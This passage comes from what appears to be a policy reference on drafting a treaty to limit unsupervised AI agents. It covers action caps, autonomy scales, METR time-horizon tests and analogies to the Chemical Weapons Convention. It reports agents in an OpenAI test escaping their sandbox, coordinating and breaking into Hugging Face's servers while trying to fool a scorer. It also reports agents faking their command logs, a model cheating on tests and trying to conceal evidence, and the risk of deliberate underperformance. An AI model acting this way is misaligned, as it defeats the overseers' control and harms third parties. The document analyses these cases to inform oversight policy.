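Osogami also rejects relying on a cap on inference compute, because researchers know less about how ability grows with it. Several people can run the same agent at once, which makes it more likely that one copy finds a harmful loophole. One run can also reuse the stored results of another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. An agent that trains itself on its own successes can later repeat them with very little computation.

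Osogami would therefore regulate the actions themselves. An inspector who knew the starting state of the world and how the world responds to each action could in principle work out the chance that a sequence of actions ends in disaster. Nobody knows the starting state, so Osogami requires a sequence to be safe from any starting state that people would normally encounter. He calls a sequence "acceptable" if it carries a low risk of human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe, and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. In the simplest version of his rule, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. For example, a regulator with enough evidence about sequences of 99 actions could allow 100, but would need evidence about sequences of 100 before allowing 101.

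That evidence would be hard to get. An agent with 20 possible actions can perform roughly 10¹²⁹ different sequences of 99 actions, so testers could try only a tiny fraction of them. Osogami shares Cohen's worry about agents that recognise tests, and adds that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date after its release. Harmless behaviour over 99 actions in testing would not rule out either possibility. He offers the rule as a baseline for further research, to use alongside training compute, and intends it to slow the growth of autonomy.

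Developers would submit a list of the actions their agent may take, a cap on how many it may take alone, and evidence that sequences shorter than the cap are safe. Each type of agent would have its own cap. The agent could count its own actions and, at the cap, either shut down or continue under a person's careful supervision. Osogami suggests counting only actions with real effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, not each word it generates. This gives developers a lot of leeway, because a single command can start a program that makes a thousand changes.

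For agents that work together, he would map all their actions as one connected graph and limit its total size. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

### One coding agent under all three

Suppose the shop's coding agent can edit files and run commands on a test copy of the website, and needs the programmer's permission only to change the live site. She asks it to fix the tax fault and goes to lunch.

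This agent is at level 4 on the Knight scale because its user acts as an approver. Mitchell and colleagues' table puts it at the top level because it writes and runs new code, although their narrower definition might not if the test copy keeps it contained. Osogami's rule requires counting the agent's actions. The agent searches the code, opens two files, makes an edit, runs the tests, makes another edit and runs the tests again before it asks to change the live site. That is six actions if opening both files counts as one, and seven if it counts as two. If only actions that affect the outside world count, the total is zero. A treaty that banned the top level of autonomy would therefore forbid this agent under Mitchell and colleagues' table but allow it under the Knight scale. A cap of ten actions would also allow it.

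The next table changes the scaffold and the permissions and leaves the weights alone.

| Set-up | User's role | What the system decides | Steps taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves every action | Low autonomy, though none of the five roles fits exactly | Fully autonomous, judging by the code it writes and runs | None |
| She approves only changes to the live site | Level 4, approver | Fully autonomous | Six or seven |
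| No approvals, only an off-switch | Level 5, observer | Fully autonomous | No limit |
| No approvals, but it can only search and read files | Level 5, observer | Multi-step agent | No limit |
| No tools; she pastes code into a chat window | Level 1, operator | Simple processor | None |

She could switch between the first three rows in seconds. An international register that listed models by autonomy level would therefore be wrong almost immediately. Certificates for each set-up would be more accurate, but no authority could keep up with millions of users changing their settings. A more practical rule would rate a product at the highest level its settings allow, and require a developer who wants a lower rating to remove the settings that exceed it.

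### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of these ratings depend on an agent staying within its permissions. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents exceeded theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI used a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each test, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's technical report describes tools for running commands and for installing software packages through an internal service, so that the agents would not need to contact the public internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the models' full capabilities. It intended the agents to work separately. Their instructions allowed them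 to exploit only the intended flaw, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for several days. Many had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave each other messages on the package service and get out to the internet. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code.

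METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This was pointless, because they already had a trick for producing the hidden data, and OpenAI's scorer never ran the extra check they were trying to bypass.

In their written reasoning, many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. At least one declined to join because the activity was malicious. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

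These numbers are approximate. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says no unexplained cuts affected its conclusions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, which OpenAI believed it had before the incident. The agents involved fit even the narrower of Mitchell and colleagues' definitions, since they wrote and ran code well beyond the limits OpenAI had set. Their place on Zeigler's scale is unclear because most were still pursuing the passing score that OpenAI had given them as a goal, but some had taken on goals from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the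 road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

Osogami was right that harmless actions can combine into a dangerous sequence, because installing a package looks like one of the safest things an agent can do. But he also wants separate agents to report their actions to each other so that their combined total stays within the limit. The July agents' extensive reporting to each other made the attack more effective.

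### Design, permission or observed behaviour

A treaty could classify an agent by what its developer designed it to do, what its operator permits it to do, or what it has been observed doing.

The advantage of classifying agents by design is that a developer can document the design before anyone runs the agent. Design is also the only basis for judging a product on the day it goes on sale. But the design of the July test called for isolated agents in a sealed environment, and a treaty inspector reading it would have classified them as low risk.

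Permission can mean an instruction or a technical barrier. In July, hundreds of agents ignored clear instructions, so a treaty should count only barriers. An inspector can check whether the software stops and waits for a person, and at which steps, without predicting how the agent will behave. By that standard, the July agents were unsupervised from the start because they could take one step after another without anyone's consent, and an inspector could have established this before the break-in.

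Observed behaviour is the best evidence of what an agent does, but it tends to arrive late. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The records may also be unreliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked part of the record to show a different command from the one that ran. These cases were small trials and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

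The best rule is probably to classify agents by the highest level of autonomy that the technical barriers permit. Observed behaviour could raise that level but never lower it, and evidence of an escape would raise it immediately. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Under this rule, the test would have lost its "isolated" status that day, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

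An operator might respond by deliberately not looking for warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. So the rule has to cover what an operator should have known as well as what it knew.

### Approval without control

Someone received an alert, looked into it and, on 27 June, decided to let the test continue. This was human oversight in the ordinary sense, and it would have satisfied a definition that required only that a person be able to intervene.

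Approval prompts can fail in the same way. Most requests are harmless, so people learn that "yes" is nearly always right and stop reading them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its requests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4, and warns that a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. It also says that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs a user to click once first have similar risks, although the second is a level lower.

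An agent that keeps trying, as the July agents did for days, is more likely to get a dangerous action past review. If an agent makes three dangerous attempts and the chance of catching each is independent, then at the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, at least one would get past a human reviewer 99.7% of the time and past the automated check about 30% of the time.

A careful reviewer also needs an accurate description of the action. The faked records illustrate the risk of a false one, because a person who approves the command on the screen has no control if the computer runs a different command.

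Agents can also approve each other's actions. On the July message board they developed rules for claiming a task, ordering a halt and vetoing a plan. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Consulting the others sometimes led to restraint, as when an agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for private data and the group did not pursue the idea. But a treaty could hardly accept approval from agents that were taking part in the same attack.

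Approval amounts to control only if the person understands what the agent is about to do, has time to think and can stop it. The person must also be likely to refuse a bad request. Inspectors could measure this by planting dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did, and recording how many the reviewers catch. If a treaty set a minimum catch rate, operators would have a reason to ask people fewer, more important questions and let software screen the rest.

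### Redrafting the sample clause

The original clause combines an agent's ability and its approval settings in a single description. The version below separates them, and is likewise an invention for this reference:

> (1) No state may run a covered agent without supervision, develop one for unsupervised use, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do either. (2) A covered agent is an AI agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more, whatever its current task and approval settings. (3) An agent runs without supervision if its technical controls let it take any action listed in the annex, or more than N actions of any kind, without a new decision by a human. That person must understand what the agent is about to do, have time to judge it and be able to stop it. Consent from another AI system or blanket consent in advance does not count. (4) An agent that bypasses its controls counts as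 running without supervision from the moment its operator knows, or should know, that it has done so.

Paragraph 2 is about how difficult a task the agent can complete, and paragraph 3 is about who has to agree before it acts. If the shop's coding agent has a ten-hour time horizon, it is a covered agent even when it is fixing a five-minute fault or sitting idle. The programmer may run it with proper approvals, but she breaks the rule if she turns them off, and proving this does not require testing the agent's ability again.

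The annex might list spending money, changing software that other people rely on, obtaining new passwords and starting other agents. Nobody would have thought to list installing a package, so paragraph 3 also limits actions of any kind. That limit has to apply jointly to agents that work together. If N were 100 and each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had stopped at that limit, they could still have taken 120,000 actions in total.

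The words "for unsupervised use" are weak because a company could sell an agent with an approval switch, tell customers to leave it on, and deny any responsibility if customers turn it off. A stricter version would require developers to lock the switch on. That is feasible when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write a new scaffold without the lock.

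Testing needs an exception because testers measure an agent's time horizon by letting it work alone. A blanket exception would have covered the July runs, which were tests. A narrower one could require independent checks of the sandbox, a named person watching the run, and a stop at the first sign that an agent has escaped.

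## Setting the limit and testing systems against it

The redrafted clause covers any agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more. Someone has to measure that horizon reliably enough for a government to restrict a company's product based on the result. METR's method is the obvious choice, since the clause already uses METR's unit.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR proposed the unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can mark the result.

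METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one contractor repairs a program in two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8). For tasks without a reliable human time, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate. It then connects the model to a scaffold, makes adjustments using a small practice set, and runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. All this takes at least a week or two.

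Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a March note on its modelling choices is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

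Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file. These horizons imply a β of about 0.6, and the resulting curve predicts success on 56% of eight-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Predicted success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at eight hours. If two agents with this slope had 50% horizons of seven and nine hours, the clause would cover only the second, although their predicted success rates on an eight-hour task would be 48% and 52%.

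### What the number measures

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. It does not measure how long the agent can work alone or how free it is from human control, so the clause has a separate paragraph on supervision.

The measure also applies to a single coherent task, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a job splits into independent parts, many agents with short horizons could therefore do a great deal of work, or damage, without any of them approaching the limit.

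Horizons also vary between kinds of work. In a January note on the limitations of the method, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for such work. A treaty therefore has to name the kind of task. Software and cybersecurity seem the right choice for a ban meant to prevent escape or self-copying, since an agent would need those skills to do either.

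The choice of success rate matters just as much. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and a poor measure of reliability. That is a good objection when deciding whether to trust an agent with the company accounts, but it applies less to a ban, because an agent that can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent. On tasks of about one and a half to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

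Raising the success rate in the clause from 50% to 80% would put Claude Opus 4.6 far below the limit. It would also exempt Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model whose 80% horizon Naam puts at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A 99% standard is not yet practical, since METR thinks it would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

### The eight-hour limit applied to real models

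The table compares METR's results with the limit. The January figures come from METR (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks, and the June figures come from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). Each interval is the range of horizons METR considers plausible at 95% confidence, given its limited sample of tasks.

| Model and measurement | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours | Best estimate | Does the interval settle it? |
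|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, January | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | Below | Yes |
| GPT-5, January | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | Below | Almost; the upper end is exactly on the limit |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | Below | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5, after a correction in March | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | Below | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after the correction | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | Above | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 | Above | No |
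| GPT-5.6 Sol, June, cheating runs discarded | 71 | 13–11,400 | Above | Yes, on paper |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June, cheating counted as success | Over 270 | None given | Above | No interval to judge by |

The March correction fixed a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow, which inflated recent models' horizons. Under a treaty, a similar correction could change a model's legal status even if the model itself hadn't changed.

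The only clear result is for o3, an older model. All three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol exceed eight hours, but METR considers none of them robust. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Marcus gives as about sixteen hours. METR warned at the same time that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

Even so, the best estimates put two publicly released models above the limit. If the treaty came into force tomorrow, agents that people now use at work would immediately need supervision.

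METR's newest update, from November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revised tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR also asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

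Naam argues that all such benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. From internal company data, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long its contractors take, and they start with little knowledge of the task, so they take longer than an employee who knows the code. The rest seems to come from real work being messier than a test. A company under investigation would prefer its own office tasks to METR's, so the treaty would have to specify one set of reference tasks for everybody.

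### Too few long tasks, and some that leaked

METR's results are least certain around the proposed limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

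The human times are also rough. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could easily take two. The longest times are the most likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon would be 8.4 hours, with a range of about 5 to 12.

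Other corrections have the opposite effect. METR leaves out attempts in which the human contractor failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data with those attempts included and finds horizons 28 to 47% longer.

Public tasks can cause a different kind of error, because a model may have seen the answers in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Most models do about as well without them, but Claude Opus 4.6's result falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make it legal. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result, since the model did especially well on a handful of public problems about optimising code.

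A developer can influence its score if it knows only the topics of the test tasks. *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the topics are public and that only 14 tasks in METR's earlier data took between one and four hours. A company could raise its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems. Under a ban, a developer would instead be tempted to lower its score. It could train its model to fail at the tested topics while keeping its other skills, so that the model would pass as weak. The reference tasks would have to be secret, but a government accused of a breach would want to see the test that put its company's model over the limit.

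### Getting a model to show what it can do

Testers can also underestimate a model by using it badly. Drawing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, depends on the prompts, scaffold, tools and amount of computing the tester allows. When METR moved its tests to new software in January, it ran the same tasks on both systems. The time horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes on the old system to 78 on the new, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Most of this difference could be chance, but METR found that o3 did significantly better on the old system. An inspector whose scaffold is worse than the one customers use will underestimate what the model can do for them.

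To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and a guide from OpenAI to setting up OpenAI's coding tool. Treaty inspectors would need at least that much access. They would also have to repeat the test when better scaffolds appeared.

Cheating makes elicitation even harder. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, hid code in its interim submissions to reveal a task's secret checks, and METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR normally marks these runs as failures. That is sensible for a benchmark, but under a treaty it would lower a cheating agent's measured horizon and so make the agent more likely to be legal. Inspectors should instead close the loophole, repeat the task, and count the exploit itself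 as evidence of ability.

The hardest problem to correct is a model that recognises the test and fails on purpose. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It says it may become more worried if later models look much better behaved, because they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI avoids penalising the model for what it writes in its reasoning, because doing so would teach it to hide its intentions there.

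Inspectors have partial remedies. They can read the model's unedited reasoning, as OpenAI allowed METR to do, or disguise tests as ordinary jobs. They can also compare the score with other evidence, and a model that does well everywhere except on the treaty's test deserves a closer look. METR made this kind of comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

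Testing won't work if the tester depends on the company being tested. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post about its evaluation before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A treaty would have to let inspectors access systems and report to other governments without the developer's permission.

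### Testing for self-replication directly

A time horizon is a broad measure of skill, and an agent could exceed eight hours without being able to do anything the supporters of a ban fear. An alternative is to test directly for dangerous abilities.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a test of self-replication called RepliBench. RepliBench divides self-replication into obtaining money and computing resources, copying the model's weights from the developer's servers, installing them on another machine, and keeping the copy running. The models the institute tested could do many of the parts but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures don't show what current agents are unable to do.

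Testing the stages separately is safer than letting an agent attempt the whole task, but the scores are hard to combine. An agent that succeeds at each of the four stages 80% of the time would complete all four only 41% of the time if the stages were independent. It might do much better if it can try another route after a failure.

Passing a test also doesn't prove that an agent is incapable of what the test checks for. If an agent fails all 100 attempts to copy itself, its true success rate could still be about 3%. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that runs a few times a week, but not for one that customers run a million times a day.

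*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the wider debate about such tests. It cites Righetti, a researcher who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would therefore first identify what evidence would persuade politicians to stop a project, then design tests to produce it. For self-replication, that evidence might be an agent copying itself from one sealed network to another and surviving an attempt to delete it.

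Righetti's first point holds only if the testers elicited the model's abilities well and the model did not deliberately underperform. The UK institute says that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Direct tests also cover only dangers somebody has thought of, whereas a general measure might at least flag an agent that could invent new ones. A drafter could combine the two by applying the clause to any agent that either reached eight hours or copied itself in a test.

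### What happens while a treaty waits

Even a perfectly measured limit may be out of date by the time the treaty takes effect. The nuclear treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force 20 months later. The chemical treaty took 51 months, from January 1993 to April 1997.

Suppose the best agents are just below the limit when the treaty is signed, and their time horizons double every four months, close to METR's estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. If the ban took effect 20 months after signature, their horizons would have doubled five times, to about 32 times the limit. With an eight-hour limit, that would be about 256 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time human work. If the ban took effect after 51 months, their horizons would have doubled 12.75 times, to about 6,900 times the limit, or some 27 years of full-time work.

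The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that the signatories do nothing in the meantime. METR has estimated the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024, while its original paper found about seven months for the period starting in 2019.

| Doubling time | After 20 months | After 51 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 115 times the limit | About 180,000 times |
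| Four months | 32 times | About 6,900 times |
| Seven months | About 7 times | About 160 times |

The right-hand column mainly shows that a wait as long as the chemical treaty's would make the original limit irrelevant. Nobody has tested an agent on a job that would take a person decades, and METR warns against reading much into horizons of months or years. METR's January tasks all suit one person working alone, while long projects usually involve several people.

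The trend is at least steadier than the individual measurements behind it. ErnestScribbler found that an error in the human times could more than double or halve a model's horizon, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error of up to 10% in a four-month doubling time would change the 32 to between 23 and 47.

The assumption that the trend will continue at a constant rate is fairer for an eight-hour limit than for a ten-minute one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so models passed through that range unusually easily. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty.

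Progress could also speed up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites two economists who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. He also finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that agents can handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend implies. Four months is a reasonable middle assumption for benchmark tasks, but probably too fast for ordinary office work.

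Drafters could try to allow for the delay by setting the limit they expect to need when the treaty takes effect. If they expected horizons to double every four months and set the limit at 256 hours, but horizons doubled every seven months, the best agents would reach only about 58 hours by then, and the ban would restrict nobody for another 15 months. Informed people often get these forecasts wrong. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest measured horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

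It would be better for the limit to apply before the treaty enters into force. International law allows states to apply a treaty provisionally, so signatories could agree to observe the limit from the day they sign.

### Fixed, revisable and precautionary limits

With a fixed limit, everyone knows what they have agreed to, and no committee can weaken it later. But writing "eight hours" into a treaty settles little unless the treaty also fixes the test. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. If the treaty froze the test, the tasks would eventually leak or become so easy that they could not distinguish one strong model from another.

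Most existing proposals for revising limits concern training compute. Scholefield and colleagues describe one in which states would meet in Geneva at least once a year, and another that calls for revisions as often as every couple of months. The EU delegates revisions to its AI Office. If the leading horizon doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold between annual meetings but only about 1.4-fold in two months, so an annual meeting of diplomats looks too slow.

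As algorithms improve, a compute limit permits more capable agents, but a horizon limit does not, because it measures ability directly. Its tests would need regular replacement, but the limit should change only when researchers learn more about which agents people can safely leave unsupervised. Companies will want the limit raised whenever their products reach it, and always agreeing would make the ban ineffective. As a safeguard, the treaty could let a technical body replace the tests and lower the limit, but require a large majority of states to raise it.

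Several of the compute proposals also set more than one threshold, with stricter duties at each higher one. A horizon treaty could require developers to notify the inspectors when their models reach a two-hour horizon and to submit to independent testing at four hours. If horizons doubled every four months, the notification would arrive about eight months before a developer's models reached the limit.

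A precautionary limit is a rule set in advance to restrict AI systems when the evidence of their safety is unclear. One version is Osogami's rule that permitted action sequences may grow longer only after shorter ones have proved safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe another, by Miotti and Wasil, that would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". AI companies have occasionally taken a similar approach voluntarily. OpenAI, for instance, added protections to GPT-5 after it could not rule out that the model might help people create biological weapons, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

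A treaty could apply precaution to time horizons by specifying which end of the interval counts. If inspectors had to show that the whole interval was above eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would not be covered, and neither would GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard scoring. This rule would also reward companies for keeping the tests vague. If developers instead had to show that the whole interval was below eight hours, the clause would cover both models, along with Claude Opus 4.5 and, by the narrowest possible margin, GPT-5. This second rule would certainly cover some harmless agents, but it would give companies a reason to pay for longer tasks and more human timings, because better measurement could free a product from the restrictions.

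Paragraph 2 of the sample clause could then read as follows, again as an invention for this reference:

> (2) An AI agent is a covered agent if it has copied itself in an official test, or if it has not been shown that the whole 95% interval for its 50% time horizon on the treaty's reference tasks is below eight hours. The testing body shall use the strongest elicitation available, keep the tasks secret and replace them at least every three months.

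Replacing the tasks every three months may be too ambitious. In January, METR still had only five human-timed tasks of eight hours or more. Adding one requires paying several skilled people for at least a day's work, with no guarantee that any of them will finish.

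## What the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a drafter

The redrafted sample clause covers agents based on how capable they are and who approves their actions, regardless of their intended purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies mainly on purpose, because industry depends on many chemicals that can also kill people. Coding agents raise a similar difficulty, since the skills that repair one shop's website would help someone break into another's.

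### Chlorine and the general purpose criterion

Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and factories use it to make plastics. In April 1915 German forces released about 160 tonnes of it near the Belgian town of Ypres, which began modern chemical warfare, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the EU research institute EUISS. A treaty therefore has to prohibit the use of chlorine as a weapon without banning the chemical outright, because towns need it for clean water.

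Under the convention's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose. Article II adds that the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses (such as industry, farming, research and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control.

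A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if an army plans to drop it on a village. The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors check more than intentions. An army base with one swimming pool, for example, would have to explain why it held 500 tonnes of chlorine.

Because the criterion does not depend on a list, it also covers chemicals that nobody has developed yet, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out. It applies to components too, so a toxic chemical and its delivery device each count as a chemical weapon even if a state stores them separately, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. The original sample clause allowed a state to keep a forbidden agent in storage. A component rule would close that gap by covering weights and a scaffold kept on separate servers for a prohibited purpose.

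### The three schedules

The criterion determines what is illegal, but inspectors can't use it to decide where to go, since almost every chemical plant handles something toxic. The convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by their danger as weapons and their commercial use. The figures in the table come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that expect an inspection.

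| Category | Kind of chemical | Sites open to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons with little or no other use, such as sarin | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
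| Schedule 3 | Past weapons and their ingredients that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Ordinary products of plants that could switch to making weapons | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies have to declare their activities at lower levels than these. For Schedule 2 chemicals, they must declare at a tenth of the inspection level, which is 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne depending on the chemical (UK government, 2025). Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in pen ink but can also be used to make mustard agent (PreventionWeb, *Chemical Warfare Agents*). An ink maker that uses nine tonnes a year must declare it but will not receive a routine inspection for that use. Plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals must declare them above 200 tonnes, or above 30 tonnes for a single chemical containing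 phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (treaty text reproduced by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention).

Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives it as an example of an unscheduled chemical that is very widely used in industry and has recently been used as a weapon. Using it to kill people is illegal, but inspectors do not routinely account for the world's supply. A treaty on AI agents would probably have the same gap, because the most common agents would be too numerous to inspect.

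### Routine inspections and trade secrets

A routine inspection usually involves two to four inspectors. The company briefs them, shows them round and opens its records. At sites with scheduled chemicals, the inspectors then draw up a mass balance, which compares what came in with what went out. Suppose a plant starts the year with 2 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, makes 12, sells 9 and turns 3 into something else. It should have 2 tonnes left. If the tank holds only 1.5, the company has to account for the missing half tonne. Inspectors also occasionally take samples.

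If a plant's operators cannot produce adequate records, or do not let inspectors see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 production, the inspectors may report an "uncertainty". Such findings are very rare, and they suggest to every other party that the state is breaking the convention. In Britain the company may also face prosecution.

The OPCW describes these visits as cooperative events at which inspectors check declarations but do not investigate. Britain receives about ten a year. The visits cost money, and Shorouk News' *طهران تتهم واشنطن بعرقلة عمل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* reports that the organisation's Director-General has warned she may have to suspend some monitoring and destruction work in 2027 because members, above all the United States, are late with their dues.

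Companies may protect their trade secrets through managed access. They can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit how many inspectors enter a room, or let the inspectors pick one filing cabinet at random. The British guide warns companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious and they must still show that they comply.

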